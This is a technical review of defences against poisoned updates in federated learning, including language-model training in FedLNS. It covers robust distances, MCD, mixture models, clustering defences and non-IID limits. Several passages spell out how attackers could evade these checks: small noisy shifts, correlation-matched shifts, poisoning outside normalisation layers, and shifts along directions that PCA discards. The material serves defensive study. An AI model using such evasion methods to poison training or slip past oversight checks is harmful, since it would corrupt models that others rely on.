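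Outliers can also pull the mean and covariance so far that ordinary points look distant, which statisticians call swamping. Hardin and Rocke (1999) discuss both masking and swamping in *The Distribution of Robust Distances*, using an artificial dataset of 75 points with 14 deliberate outliers. Only one of the 14 stood out when the mean and covariance were calculated from all the points, but all 14 stood out when the estimates were resistant to outliers.

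A separate search for near-duplicates may catch attackers who send identical updates. *STAR-FL* (2026) builds on the observation that poisoned updates are more uniform than honest ones. Attackers can respond by varying their updates slightly.

### Shifts too small to stand out

Masking helps attackers who are far from the honest clients. The small-shift attack, which adds z standard deviations to the honest mean of every parameter, doesn't need it. Suppose the auditor measures p parameters directly, honest values vary independently, and the auditor knows the true mean and variance of each. The malicious update's squared distance is

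$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{(z\sigma_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} = p\,z^2 .$$

Honest updates score p on average, so any malicious update with z below 1 is closer to the centre than a typical honest one. With 100 parameters and z = 0.5, the malicious update scores 25, while honest updates average 100 with a standard deviation of about 14.

An auditor could flag unusually low scores as well as high ones. In this example, only 1% of honest updates would score below 70, so the attacker's score of 25 would stand out. To avoid this, the attacker can add random noise with a variance of (1 − z²)σ² to each parameter, which brings the expected score back to p. The noise mostly cancels out when averaged over many clients and rounds, but the shift remains.

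Correlations between features can expose the attack. If two features have a correlation of −0.9, shifting both up by one standard deviation gives a squared distance of 20, because honest clients rarely raise both. With a correlation of +0.9, the same shift gives only 1.05. An attacker who knows the correlations can choose which parameters to raise and which to lower so that the shift matches the pattern of honest updates.

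### Robust estimates and their costs

Masking works because the attackers' updates affect the mean and covariance. The simplest fix is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation for Gaussian data.

Suppose eight honest clients report −1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 for a feature, and two attackers each report 100. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 42.2, so each attacker is only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean. The median is 0.3 and the scaled median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1.19, so each attacker is 84 scaled MADs from the median, and the furthest honest client is 1.3 scaled MADs away.

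The MAD wastes information when nobody attacks. With Gaussian data, a MAD from 50 clients is about as precise as a standard deviation from 18. The more serious problem is that the method treats each feature separately and ignores correlation. It would not flag the point (1, −1), which is only one standard deviation from the mean on each feature.

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) keeps the correlation. It searches for the h clients, at least half of the total, whose updates have the covariance matrix with the smallest determinant and so fill the smallest ellipsoid. It then uses the mean and covariance of those updates, rescaled to correct for the selection. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) applies the method to 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the wines, while the robust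 version clearly separated seven. In an analysis of only two of the measurements, the outliers produced a correlation of −0.37, while the robust estimate was 0.10.

Checking every possible half is impractical. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of 20 clients, and about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 of 100. The standard algorithm, FastMCD, starts from random groups of p + 1 clients. For each group, it computes the mean and covariance, finds the h clients nearest to that mean in Mahalanobis distance, recomputes from those h, and repeats. Each repetition lowers the determinant or leaves it the same. FastMCD takes two such steps from every start, continues with the ten best results until they stop changing, and keeps the one with the smallest determinant. This may not be the true minimum, and different random starts can give different answers.

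The method needs more than twice as many clients as features to work, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five times as many. By that recommendation, a round of 50 clients supports at most nine features. Adding features also slightly lowers the method's resistance to attack. In a round of 50, it takes 24 malicious clients to make the estimates useless with two features, and 20 with ten.

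Ignoring up to half of the clients makes the estimates less precise. In large Gaussian samples with two features, the most robust version estimates variances only as precisely as the ordinary method would from 6% of the data. With ten features, the figure is 20.5%. A second pass, which discards only the clients beyond a cut-off and recomputes the estimates from the rest, raises these figures to 45.5% and 82%.

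The threshold also needs care, because the exact distribution of robust distances is unknown. Many programs set it at the 97.5% point of the chi-squared distribution. Even if the distances followed that distribution, an auditor would flag at least one client in 72% of rounds with 50 honest clients. In small samples the actual rate is higher. Hardin and Rocke explain that the most distant points almost never enter the half-sample, so they behave like points outside the data used for estimation, and their distances are closer to a scaled F distribution, which has a longer tail than the chi-squared.

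An auditor can instead set the threshold by simulation, repeatedly generating Gaussian data with as many clients and features as the real round, running the whole procedure on each simulated round, and recording the largest distance. Cerioli and colleagues report that such thresholds control false positives well even with 50 observations and 10 variables, although they may miss real outliers.

They prefer forward search, which begins with a small group of central points, usually p + 1, and adds the nearest remaining points, recomputing the mean and covariance each time. As long as no outliers have entered, the next point is normally only slightly further away than the last. A sudden jump in distance suggests that the honest points have run out. The number of points left out therefore depends on the data, whereas the MCD requires the user to choose h in advance.

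Shrinkage helps when there are too few clients for the number of features. The auditor replaces the covariance matrix S with a blend, ρT + (1 − ρ)S, where T is a simple matrix such as the identity and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The blend always has an inverse, and clients no longer all get the same distance. But shrinkage towards the identity weakens the correlations that made the Mahalanobis distance useful. In the two-feature example, ρ = 0.1 reduces the squared distance of (1, −1) from 20 to 10.5, and ρ = 0.5 reduces it to 3.6, below the threshold of 9.21. The chi-squared threshold also no longer applies, so the auditor has to set a new one by simulation or from earlier rounds.

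Plain shrinkage does nothing against masking, because the attackers' updates still enter S. A regularised version of the MCD applies shrinkage to the h selected clients, which addresses both problems. Hubert and colleagues report that this version performs well in simulations with up to 1,000 dimensions.

Leaving out the tested client does not prevent a group of clients from masking each other. If two of ten clients send the same extreme value for one feature, an auditor who tests one of them still has the other among the nine used for comparison. The tested client's squared distance then stays below 7.1 however extreme the value is, which is under the 1% threshold of 12.5 for nine comparison clients.

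### Scoring fragments of updates

Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, found a way around the shortage of clients by taking many data points from each one. Their method, ARIBA, examines one convolutional layer, a type of layer that scans an image with many small grids of weights called kernels. It works in four steps:

1. The server subtracts the average update from every client's update and cuts the chosen layer into its kernels.
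2. It pools the kernels of all clients, computes one mean and one covariance matrix, and finds the Mahalanobis distance of every kernel.
3. It marks the most distant kernels as outliers. If it expects ten malicious clients, it marks as many kernels as ten clients have between them.
4. It counts each client's outliers and removes the ten clients with the most.

A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 4,096 kernels, often with nine weights each. Fifty clients therefore supply 204,800 points in nine dimensions, far more than are needed to estimate the covariance matrix. But kernels from the same client are not independent, so they provide weaker evidence than one kernel from each of 204,800 clients would.

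The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five malicious clients among 50. Near convergence, the attackers attempted model replacement, which required scaling by a factor of 50. They divided this equally, each multiplying their update by ten. The server removed ten clients, on the assumption that ten were malicious. Mi and colleagues measured each backdoor on 30 test images.

| Backdoor | Chosen error, no defence | Chosen error, ARIBA | Ordinary accuracy, no defence / ARIBA |
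|---|---|---|---|
| Particular mislabelled images | 90% | 13% | 88.87% / 90.01% |
| Pixel pattern | 83% | 0% | 98.85% / 99.24% |
| Natural feature, such as a green car | 67% | 23% | 71.30% / 72.94% |

ARIBA removed all five attackers in every case. The remaining errors were four and seven images out of 30, and a clean model may also misclassify some of these. The comparison uses few images, and all experiments used the same random seed.

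The attackers in this test were easy to find. If honest kernel weights vary independently with variance 1 and malicious ones are ten times larger, the pooled variance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. The squared distance of malicious kernels then averages 9 × 100/10.9, or about 83, while that of honest kernels averages about 0.8. The malicious kernels inflate the covariance, but they point in many directions, so they don't mask each other as identical points would. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that a simple length check also caught these attacks.

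Mi and colleagues therefore tried stealthier attacks. Some attackers added a penalty to their training to keep their updates close to normal. ARIBA still removed all of these updates, and the penalty made the backdoor less effective. Other attackers enlarged their updates less, and ARIBA missed some that were enlarged only slightly or not at all. Mi and colleagues consider such backdoors too weak to be a threat, but small malicious changes can accumulate over many rounds.

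The paper also reports confidence scores of 0.79 to 0.95 for the three backdoors. It defines this score as the number of malicious kernels marked as outliers divided by the number of kernels ten clients have. Five attackers have only half that many, so the score cannot exceed 0.5. The published figures must come from a different calculation, and they are not good evidence of how clearly the method separated attackers from honest clients.

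A bigger practical limitation is that ARIBA has no threshold. It removes the same number of clients in every round, which is ten with these settings. At least five of those are honest when there are five attackers, and all ten are honest when there are none. As with the autoencoder, removal is therefore weak evidence that a client is an attacker. Overestimating the number of attackers hardly affected accuracy in the tests, but underestimating it necessarily lets some attackers through.

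ARIBA also assumes that honest clients have roughly similar data, and its experiments did not include clients with dissimilar data. *GShield* (2025) points out that differences in clients' data increase the variance of honest updates and make simple distance tests much less effective.

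## Sorting updates with mixture models and clustering

The Mahalanobis test compares every client with a single group, and colluding attackers can distort that group's mean and covariance. A mixture model can put the attackers in a separate group. In the earlier example with eight honest clients near 0 and two attackers at 100, the attackers lie only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean of a single Gaussian. If the attackers have their own Gaussian, the one fitted to the honest clients has a standard deviation of about 0.75, and the attackers lie more than 130 standard deviations from its mean.

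To use such a model, the auditor has to decide how many groups to fit, how much covariance to estimate and which group to reject.

### Fitting a Gaussian mixture

A Gaussian mixture with c components describes a client's feature vector x by the density

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{c} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of clients in component k and $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$. The auditor knows neither these parameters nor which client belongs to which component. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and repeats two steps:

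1. **Expectation.** For each client i and component k, it computes the probability that the client belongs to the component:

$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

2. **Maximisation.** It treats these probabilities as fractions of a client and recomputes the parameters, with $n_k = \sum_i r_{ik}$:

$$\pi_k = \frac{n_k}{n}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i r_{ik}\,x_i, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i r_{ik}\,(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^{T}$$

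EM never lowers the likelihood of the data from one repetition to the next, but it can stop short of the best solution, so programs usually try several starting points. K-means, a simpler related method, assigns each client wholly to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its clients and repeats. It gives no probabilities and ignores differences in spread between clusters.

Suppose the feature is an update's cosine similarity to some reference. EM has found an honest component centred at 0.8 with weight 0.7 and a malicious one centred at 0.2 with weight 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A client at 0.50 is three standard deviations from both centres, so only the weights matter, and the client is honest with probability 0.70. A client at 0.45 is 3.5 standard deviations from the honest centre and 2.5 from the malicious one, so its probability of being honest is

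$$\frac{0.7\,e^{-3.5^2/2}}{0.7\,e^{-3.5^2/2} + 0.3\,e^{-2.5^2/2}} \approx 0.10 .$$

These probabilities only compare the components with each other. The client at 0.50 fits neither group, since only about one honest client in 370 lies that far from the honest centre. The error can be worse when the components have unequal spreads. If the attackers send nearly identical updates, their component might have a standard deviation of 0.02. A client at −0.1 is then 9 standard deviations from the honest centre but 15 from the malicious one, so the model classifies it as honest with near certainty. The auditor can prevent this by also rejecting any client whose Mahalanobis distance from the honest component is too large.

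A component can also shrink onto a single client, even an ordinary one, so that its variance approaches zero and the likelihood grows without limit. Programmers prevent this by adding a small constant to each variance. In a round with one attacker, a correct component for malicious updates would also contain just one client, so the result depends partly on the constant they choose.

### How many groups to fit

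Forcing clients into two clusters does the most harm when nobody attacks. Suppose 50 honest clients each report one feature value drawn from the same Gaussian, and the auditor runs k-means with two clusters. The boundary falls near the mean, and the two centres end up about 1.6 standard deviations apart. If the auditor rejects one cluster, it discards about 25 honest updates.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) offers a way to choose the number of components. For a model with c components it is

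$$\text{BIC}(c) = -2\ln \hat L_c + q_c \ln n$$

where $\hat L_c$ is the highest likelihood the model reaches, $q_c$ is its number of free parameters and n is the number of clients. The auditor fits one component and then two, and chooses the model with the lower BIC.

With one feature, a single Gaussian has two parameters and a mixture of two has five. For 50 clients, BIC therefore selects the mixture only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.5 × ln 50, or about 5.9. In the example with centres at 0.8 and 0.2, the increase would be about 23, so BIC would select the mixture.

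A lower BIC for two components than for one means that two Gaussians describe the data better, which can happen without an attack. Update lengths often have a long upper tail that one Gaussian fits badly, and honest clients with different data can form their own groups.

### How much covariance to estimate

A mixture of two components with p features has one free weight, 2p means and, if each component has its own full covariance matrix, p(p + 1) variances and covariances. That makes 11 parameters for two features and 131 for ten. The auditor can reduce the number by using one covariance matrix for both components or by ignoring correlations, which makes each matrix diagonal.

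| Features | Two full matrices | One shared full matrix | Two diagonal matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 131 | 76 | 41 |
| 50 | 2,651 | 1,376 | 201 |

The smaller component limits what the auditor can estimate. Ten attackers vary along at most nine directions, so their covariance matrix for ten features has no inverse. Sharing one covariance matrix across components avoids this problem and stops a component from shrinking onto one client, but it assumes that attackers vary as much as honest clients do, which is false when attackers send near-identical updates.

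Diagonal covariance matrices need the fewest parameters when there are many features, but they can lead BIC to favour too many components. Suppose 50 honest clients have two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9. Two diagonal components, one where both features are high and one where both are low, fit these clients better than one does. The second component raises the log-likelihood by about 16, while its five extra parameters require a rise of only 9.8. BIC would therefore usually split the honest clients into two groups.

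### Which group is malicious

EM and k-means separate clients into groups but do not identify which group is malicious. Many defences reject the smaller group, on the assumption that honest clients form a majority in every round. Attackers can outnumber honest clients in a round even when most clients overall are honest. If 80 of 200 clients are malicious and the server samples 20 at random, this happens in about 12% of rounds. The smaller group may also consist of honest clients with unusual data.

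An auditor can instead reject the tighter group, because colluding attackers often send similar updates. This rule works even if most clients are attackers. But like any search for similar updates, it misses lone attackers and attackers who vary their updates, and it can reject honest clients whose data is almost identical.

The auditor can choose which group to reject without considering size or tightness if it has a reference, meaning updates it has reason to trust. These could be the updates of known honest clients or the median of many past updates. The auditor rejects the group farther from the reference. This method fails if attackers have influenced the reference or can stay close to it, and it penalises honest clients whose data differ from the data behind the reference.

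All these rules reject at least one client whenever the model finds two groups. To reject fewer honest clients, the auditor could reject a group only if it is also more than a fixed distance from the accepted group.

### FedLNS

Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*, combine a mixture model with a reference built from many clients. Their method examines only a network's normalisation layers, which have few parameters but occur throughout a language model. The server proceeds as follows:

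1. It extracts each client's signature, which is the change in all trainable parameters of the normalisation layers.
2. It stores the signature in a bank that holds the latest one from every client seen so far, including clients it later rejects. Screening starts once the bank covers half the population.
3. For each parameter, it computes the median and the MAD over the bank. It subtracts the median from the client's value and divides by the MAD.
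4. It takes the median size of these scaled values as the client's deviation score.
5. It fits one and two diagonal Gaussian components to the round's scaled signatures and chooses between them by BIC.
6. If BIC selects one component, the server keeps everyone. If it selects two, the server keeps the component with the lower median deviation score.

The server then averages the full updates of the clients it kept. The rule does not require the number of malicious clients as an input, and it can still work in a round where attackers are the majority, because the reference comes from the whole bank.

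The experiments used 200 clients, with 20 sampled in each of 200 rounds. Up to 40% were malicious. These clients left their input text intact, replaced every word fragment (token) the model should have predicted with a random one, and then trained as prescribed. This is a fairly crude form of data poisoning. Li and colleagues trained three small language models from scratch: a GPT-style model on Wikipedia text, a BERT-style model on Shakespeare and a LLaMA-style model on Stack Overflow posts.

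The table gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In every column of results except the first, 40% of clients were malicious. The FLAME results come from a simplified version of that defence.

| Model and client data | Averaging, no attack | Averaging | Multi-Krum | FLAME | FedLNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, similar | 1,243 | 1,591 | 1,450 | 1,524 | 1,282 |
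| GPT-style, dissimilar | 1,211 | 1,596 | 1,580 | 1,638 | 1,287 |
| BERT-style, similar | 660 | 795 | 726 | 819 | 698 |
| BERT-style, dissimilar | 576 | 732 | 804 | 964 | 658 |
| LLaMA-style, similar | 213 | 287 | 229 | 265 | 217 |
| LLaMA-style, dissimilar | 215 | 289 | 233 | 269 | 220 |

FedLNS did best in every row and also beat the median, trimmed mean and norm clipping. The GPT-style results are the clearest because the differences are far larger than the variation among the three training runs. For the BERT-style model with dissimilar data, the standard deviation between runs was 92 for FedLNS and 83 for averaging, so the gap of 74 between them is weak evidence that FedLNS is better. With 10% or 20% malicious clients and similar data, FLAME was slightly better than FedLNS on the BERT-style model. With a perplexity above 1,200, the GPT-style model had learned little even without an attack.

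Sampling put Multi-Krum at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues set it to keep 12 of the 20 updates because they expected eight attackers per round. About 40% of rounds contain nine or more attackers, and in those rounds Multi-Krum has to accept at least one malicious update.

The tests give little support for choosing the number of components by BIC. Li and colleagues compared BIC with a rule that always splits the clients in two, and the resulting models were nearly identical, even when every client was honest. For the GPT-style model with similar data and no attack, both rules gave a perplexity of 1,246.57 with a standard deviation of 2.52. If the rules had kept different clients, those figures would have differed, so BIC probably selected two components in almost every round.

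The large number of features may be the cause. A standard GPT-style network with 12 layers and a width of 256 has 12,800 normalisation parameters, while each round has 20 clients. For each feature, BIC requires the second component to raise the log-likelihood by about ln 20, or 3.0. Putting one ordinary client in its own component can raise it by about 5 per feature, because FedLNS allows variances as low as 0.0001.

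Without an attack, perplexity under FedLNS was within 1% of plain averaging on all three models when clients held similar data. When their data differed, the BERT-style model's perplexity was 12% higher than under plain averaging (644 compared with 576), perhaps because the server rejected honest clients that had data the others lacked. Li and colleagues did not report how many honest clients the server rejected.

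The paper also recommends waiting until the bank covers as many clients as possible. Waiting for 75% coverage instead of starting at once reduced perplexity over the first ten screened rounds by 11% to 75%, depending on the model. However, the paper describes the waiting period inconsistently. In the algorithm the global model stays frozen, but in the accompanying explanation all clients contribute to it. If the model did train during that period, the runs that waited longer had trained for more rounds, which could explain their lower perplexity.

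FedLNS assumes an honest server and clients with permanent identities, fewer than half of them malicious. The threat model excludes fake identities and attackers who make their changes to the normalisation layers look honest. The second exclusion matters because such imitation could be easy. An attacker could leave the normalisation layers untouched and poison the rest of the model, which gives a signature of zero. If honest changes to most parameters vary around zero, that signature is closer to the median than a typical honest one. A group of such attackers would have the lower deviation score, so the server would keep them and reject the honest clients.

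### Clustering by k-means

*STAR-FL* defends against backdoors. The server reduces each client's last-layer changes to two principal components and runs k-means with two clusters. It then labels as malicious the cluster whose clients have the higher average cosine similarity to one another. It also compares each client's update with that client's past updates.

Cosine similarity after this reduction depends on a cluster's distance from the origin as well as its tightness. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the overall mean first, so the cluster with more updates lies nearer to the origin. If attackers make up 10% of the round, the malicious centre is nine times as far from the origin as the honest one. Even if both clusters are equally wide, the smaller one covers a narrower range of directions from the origin, so its updates have higher cosine similarity to each other. The rule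 is therefore biased towards rejecting the smaller cluster.

The experiments used 20 clients, ten of them per round. With 30% malicious, the backdoor succeeded in 3.6% of cases on Fashion-MNIST and 4.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% and 77.5% under plain averaging. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 78.1% to 72.6%. STAR-FL also reverses the update to any parameter on which the remaining clients disagree about the sign, and that probably accounts for much of the loss. With 10% malicious clients, the study tested parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10:

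| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering alone | 4.6% | 78.2% |
| Sign rule alone | 4.7% | 75.3% |
| Clustering and sign rule | 4.6% | 74.0% |

Clustering was thus as effective as the sign rule and reduced accuracy less. Yet most of these rounds contained no poisoned update, because the two attackers poisoned their data only every third round and the server did not always sample them. Rejecting honest clients did little harm when everyone held similar data, since the remaining clients could provide similar updates.

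It is also unclear which clients STAR-FL rejects. According to the text, the server removes clients that both checks flag, but in the algorithm it keeps only those that both checks clear. Since k-means always produces a suspect cluster, the algorithm's rule rejects clients in every round. When clients' data are dissimilar, the server chooses the number of clusters by the gap statistic, which compares how compact the clusters are with how compact they would be in unstructured data. On CIFAR-100, the version with the gap statistic reduced the backdoor's success rate from 52% to 7%, but also reduced accuracy from 59.3% to 53.6%.

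### Clustering by density

Density-based clustering can leave some clients ungrouped. DBSCAN, the standard method, starts a cluster wherever enough points lie within a chosen radius of one another, extends it through neighbouring points, and treats isolated points as noise. HDBSCAN is a variant that does not need a fixed radius.

FLAME, a defence published in 2022, uses HDBSCAN to cluster updates by the cosine distances between them. A cluster must contain more than half of the round's clients, so at most one can form, and the server rejects all updates outside it. The server then clips the accepted updates to the round's median length and adds noise to the result. The cluster can include every client when all are honest and similar, but it may consist of attackers if they are the majority.

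The version that Li and colleagues tested always forms two clusters and keeps the larger. With this defense and similar data, the GPT-style model had a perplexity of 1,324 without an attack, 1,355 with 30% malicious clients and 1,524 with 40%. Attackers outnumber honest clients in about 1% of rounds when 30% of clients are malicious and in about 12% when 40% are, which probably explains the sudden deterioration.

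*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the majority assumption with a few clients the server knows to be honest. The server reduces all updates to two principal components and measures the distances between the known honest clients. It sorts these distances from smallest to largest and uses the one a fifth of the way up the list as the DBSCAN radius. It then keeps the cluster that contains the two clients whose distance set the radius or, if no cluster contains both, the cluster nearest to them. Members must also lie within three times the radius of a known honest client, which prevents attackers from forming a chain of updates that leads away from the honest group.

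This can leave out honest clients at the edge of the cluster. A small neural network therefore generates artificial points around the cluster, and the server runs DBSCAN again. Honest clients can rejoin the cluster if these points connect them to it. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the accepted updates with equal weights, so a client can't change its weight by reporting a false data count.

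Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who decided in each round whether to attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The first figure in each cell is for the small-shift attack and the second for Min-Max.

| Defence | Method | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | None | 37.1 / 43.3 | 16.8 / 15.6 |
| DPFLA | K-means, keeps larger cluster | 39.5 / 41.4 | 17.1 / 16.9 |
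| FLGuardian | Clusters measurements from each layer | 80.4 / 80.1 | 16.6 / 16.6 |
| FLTrust | Compares with trusted update | 56.5 / 53.4 | 20.2 / 19.0 |
| EnCAgg | DBSCAN with known honest clients | 81.0 / 80.6 | 80.7 / 80.4 |

With 10% malicious clients, FLGuardian did almost as well as EnCAgg, so density-based clustering was not essential there. At 60%, every defence except EnCAgg failed. Much of EnCAgg's advantage comes from having some clients known to be honest, which the other defences lacked. A server with such clients could also average only their updates, but the comparison does not include this option. On a news-recommendation task with 10% malicious clients, the artificial points improved results by only about 0.1 percentage points, and the reduction to two dimensions improved them by about 0.7.

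An attacker can exploit that reduction by changing the update only in directions that the two components leave out. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack with attackers who knew the defence and the honest updates. With 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg kept an accuracy of 94.7%, while the other defences fell to between 69.7% and 76.1%.

The number of attackers limits this approach. If a share e of clients all shift by t in the same direction, they add a variance of e(1 − e)t² along it. Once that exceeds the variance of the second component, the direction becomes one of the two that the server examines. When 60% of clients collude, they can shift by only about twice the second component's standard deviation before this happens. A smaller group can shift further, by about 3.3 standard deviations at 10%, but averaging dilutes its effect more.

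## When honest clients have different data

The tests described so far treat an update far from the others as suspicious, but an honest client with unusual data sends such an update too. Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) if every client's examples come from the same distribution. Client data are usually non-IID because people photograph different things and hospitals treat different patients. An auditor has to separate malicious outliers from honest ones, and sometimes no rule can do so from the updates alone.

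### How clients' data differ

Under label skew, clients hold the classes in different proportions. One phone may contain mostly photos of dogs and another mostly photos of cars. Under feature shift, the same class looks different from client to client, as when one person writes a 7 with a crossbar and another writes it without one. Clients can also hold unequal amounts of data. A client that makes one pass over 1,000 examples in batches of ten takes 100 training steps, while a client with 100 examples takes ten. The first client usually sends a longer update, so a length test may flag that client merely because it has more data.

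Most standard datasets come as a single collection, and researchers have to divide them among simulated clients. The usual method draws the shares of each class from a Dirichlet distribution,

$$(q_1,\dots,q_K) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha),$$

and gives client k a fraction $q_k$ of that class's examples. The K shares sum to one. Each averages 1/K, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K\alpha+1}} .$$

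With ten clients, a client's share of a class averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for α = 10, 9 for α = 1, 12 for α = 0.5 and 21 for α = 0.1. A smaller α means more skew, and at α = 0.1 one or two clients often hold most of a class.

A harsher method sorts the examples by label, cuts the sorted list into equal pieces called shards, and gives each client one or two. On MNIST, a client with two shards typically has images of about two of the ten digits.

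Both methods create label skew, but real clients often differ in several ways at once. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FEMNIST, whose writers have distinct handwriting and contributed very different amounts of it. An auditor that works well on a Dirichlet split may still flag honest clients with unusual handwriting.

### What happens to each test

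Suppose an auditor measures one feature of each client's update. For 40 honest clients, the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten other honest clients have data from a rare class, and for them the mean is 6 with the same standard deviation. One attacker sends an update with a value of −5.

The mean of the 50 honest values is 1.2, and their standard deviation is √(1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 6²) = 2.6. The attacker's value is only 2.4 standard deviations from this mean, so it passes a 1% test, which for one feature rejects values more than 2.58 standard deviations away. Measured against the 40 similar clients alone, it would be five standard deviations from the mean.

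The median and the MAD give a much narrower range. The median is about 0.3 and the scaled MAD about 1.4, so the attacker is 3.8 scaled MADs from the centre and the auditor flags it. But a typical client with the rare class is 4.1 scaled MADs away, and the auditor also flags about 98% of those clients. The minimum covariance determinant has the same weakness, because it fits its estimates to the most concentrated part of the data.

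If the auditor fits a Gaussian mixture, BIC will select two components, because the second raises the log-likelihood by about 23, far more than the 5.9 required. But the two components correspond to the two honest groups. The mixture assigns the attacker to the larger group, which is nearer, so an auditor that rejects the smaller group removes ten honest clients and keeps the attacker.

| Test | Attacker at −5 | Ten honest clients near 6 |
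|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | Passes | Nearly all pass |
| Median and MAD | Flagged | Nearly all flagged |
| Mixture, smaller group rejected | Passes | All rejected |

The auditor could instead keep both groups and flag only clients that are far from both. That gives the right answer here, but it would also accept ten attackers who sent values near 6.

### Why some cases are undecidable

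Suppose eight of ten clients report 0 and two report 1. If all ten are honest, the right average is 0.2. If the two that report 1 are malicious, the right average is 0, the average of the other eight.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so a fixed rule must return the same result r. Its error is |r − 0.2| in the first case and |r| in the second. These errors add up to at least 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more. Randomizing the rule does not help, because the same argument applies to the average errors.

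A rule that returns 0.1 reaches this limit. An auditor that has to accept or reject whole updates can't quite reach it, because its result is 0 if it rejects both clients, 0.2 if it accepts both, and 1/9 (about 0.11) if it rejects one.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this kind of ambiguity into a general lower bound. Let δ be the share of malicious clients. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of honest client i over all its data, and $\bar g$ the average over the set G of honest clients. The bound assumes a limit ζ² on how much honest clients disagree:

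$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} \lVert g_i - \bar g \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2 .$$

For any training method, there is then some set of clients for which the final model still has

$$\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4} .$$

At the best model for the honest clients, $\bar g$ is zero, so a nonzero gradient at the end of training means that training has stopped at a different model. With δ = 0.2 and ζ² = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.01, so the gradient's length is at least 0.1, as in the ten-client example. Doubling the typical disagreement ζ doubles this minimum length, and doubling the share of attackers δ raises it by about 41%.

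The proof assumes that attackers can send anything and that the server has no other information about who is honest. Its honest clients have simple bowl-shaped losses, so the difficulty does not come from the complexity of neural networks. It does not come from noise either, so more rounds of training cannot remove it. However, the bound describes a worst case, in which some sets of clients defeat every rule, and a real set of clients may be easier.

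Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a way around it. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data perfectly, all honest gradients shrink to zero together near the optimum, and an attacker who keeps pushing stands out. Their theorem requires the average squared disagreement between honest clients to stay below B² times the squared length of $\bar g$, with

$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta}$$

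where c depends on the aggregation rule. In their proof for the geometric median, c is at least 16. With 20% malicious clients, B² must therefore stay below about 0.005, so honest gradients can typically differ from their average by only 7% of its length. They found that B² falls as the network grows, but clients with very different data are unlikely to satisfy such a strict condition.

### Accuracy lost without an attacker

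Rules that favour typical updates can cause harm even when every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this with a version of MNIST in which each digit was about half as common as the one before. They sorted the examples by label and divided them equally among 24 clients (20 according to the paper's main text). At those proportions, half the clients hold only the most common digit, and the seven rarest digits together make up about three clients' data.

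The table gives accuracy in percent. Centred clipping starts from a guess of the average and limits each update's distance from that guess. The last column shows the effect of bucketing, which averages random pairs of updates before applying the rule.

| Rule | IID | Non-IID | Non-IID, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 95.6 |
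| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 97.3 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

These figures understate the damage because the test set contained the digits in the same unequal proportions. A model that recognised only the three most common digits would score about 87%. The median and the geometric median scored lower, and Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models had learned only the two or three most common digits. An auditor that rejected the three most unusual clients in this experiment could exclude seven of the ten digits.

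Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, tried to avoid such exclusions by comparing each client with its own previous update instead of with other clients. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. If the new update has a negative cosine similarity to the previous one, the score drops to 0. Otherwise it falls by

$$\beta\,\Big[\,1 - \cos(\Delta_t, \Delta_{t-1}) + \lVert \Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1} \rVert\,\Big]$$

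with β = 0.1. The server then draws a smooth curve of how the scores are distributed, splits the clients at the curve's low points and averages only the updates of the highest-scoring group.

The experiments used 100 clients, with 80 taking part in each round, and a Dirichlet data split with α = 0.5. Without an attack, accuracy was 83.67% on MNIST and 61.31% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 83.77% and 61.30% under plain averaging. When 20% of clients were malicious, accuracy stayed above 82% on MNIST and 60% on Fashion-MNIST under six untargeted attacks, including Min-Max, Min-Sum and Fang's attacks.

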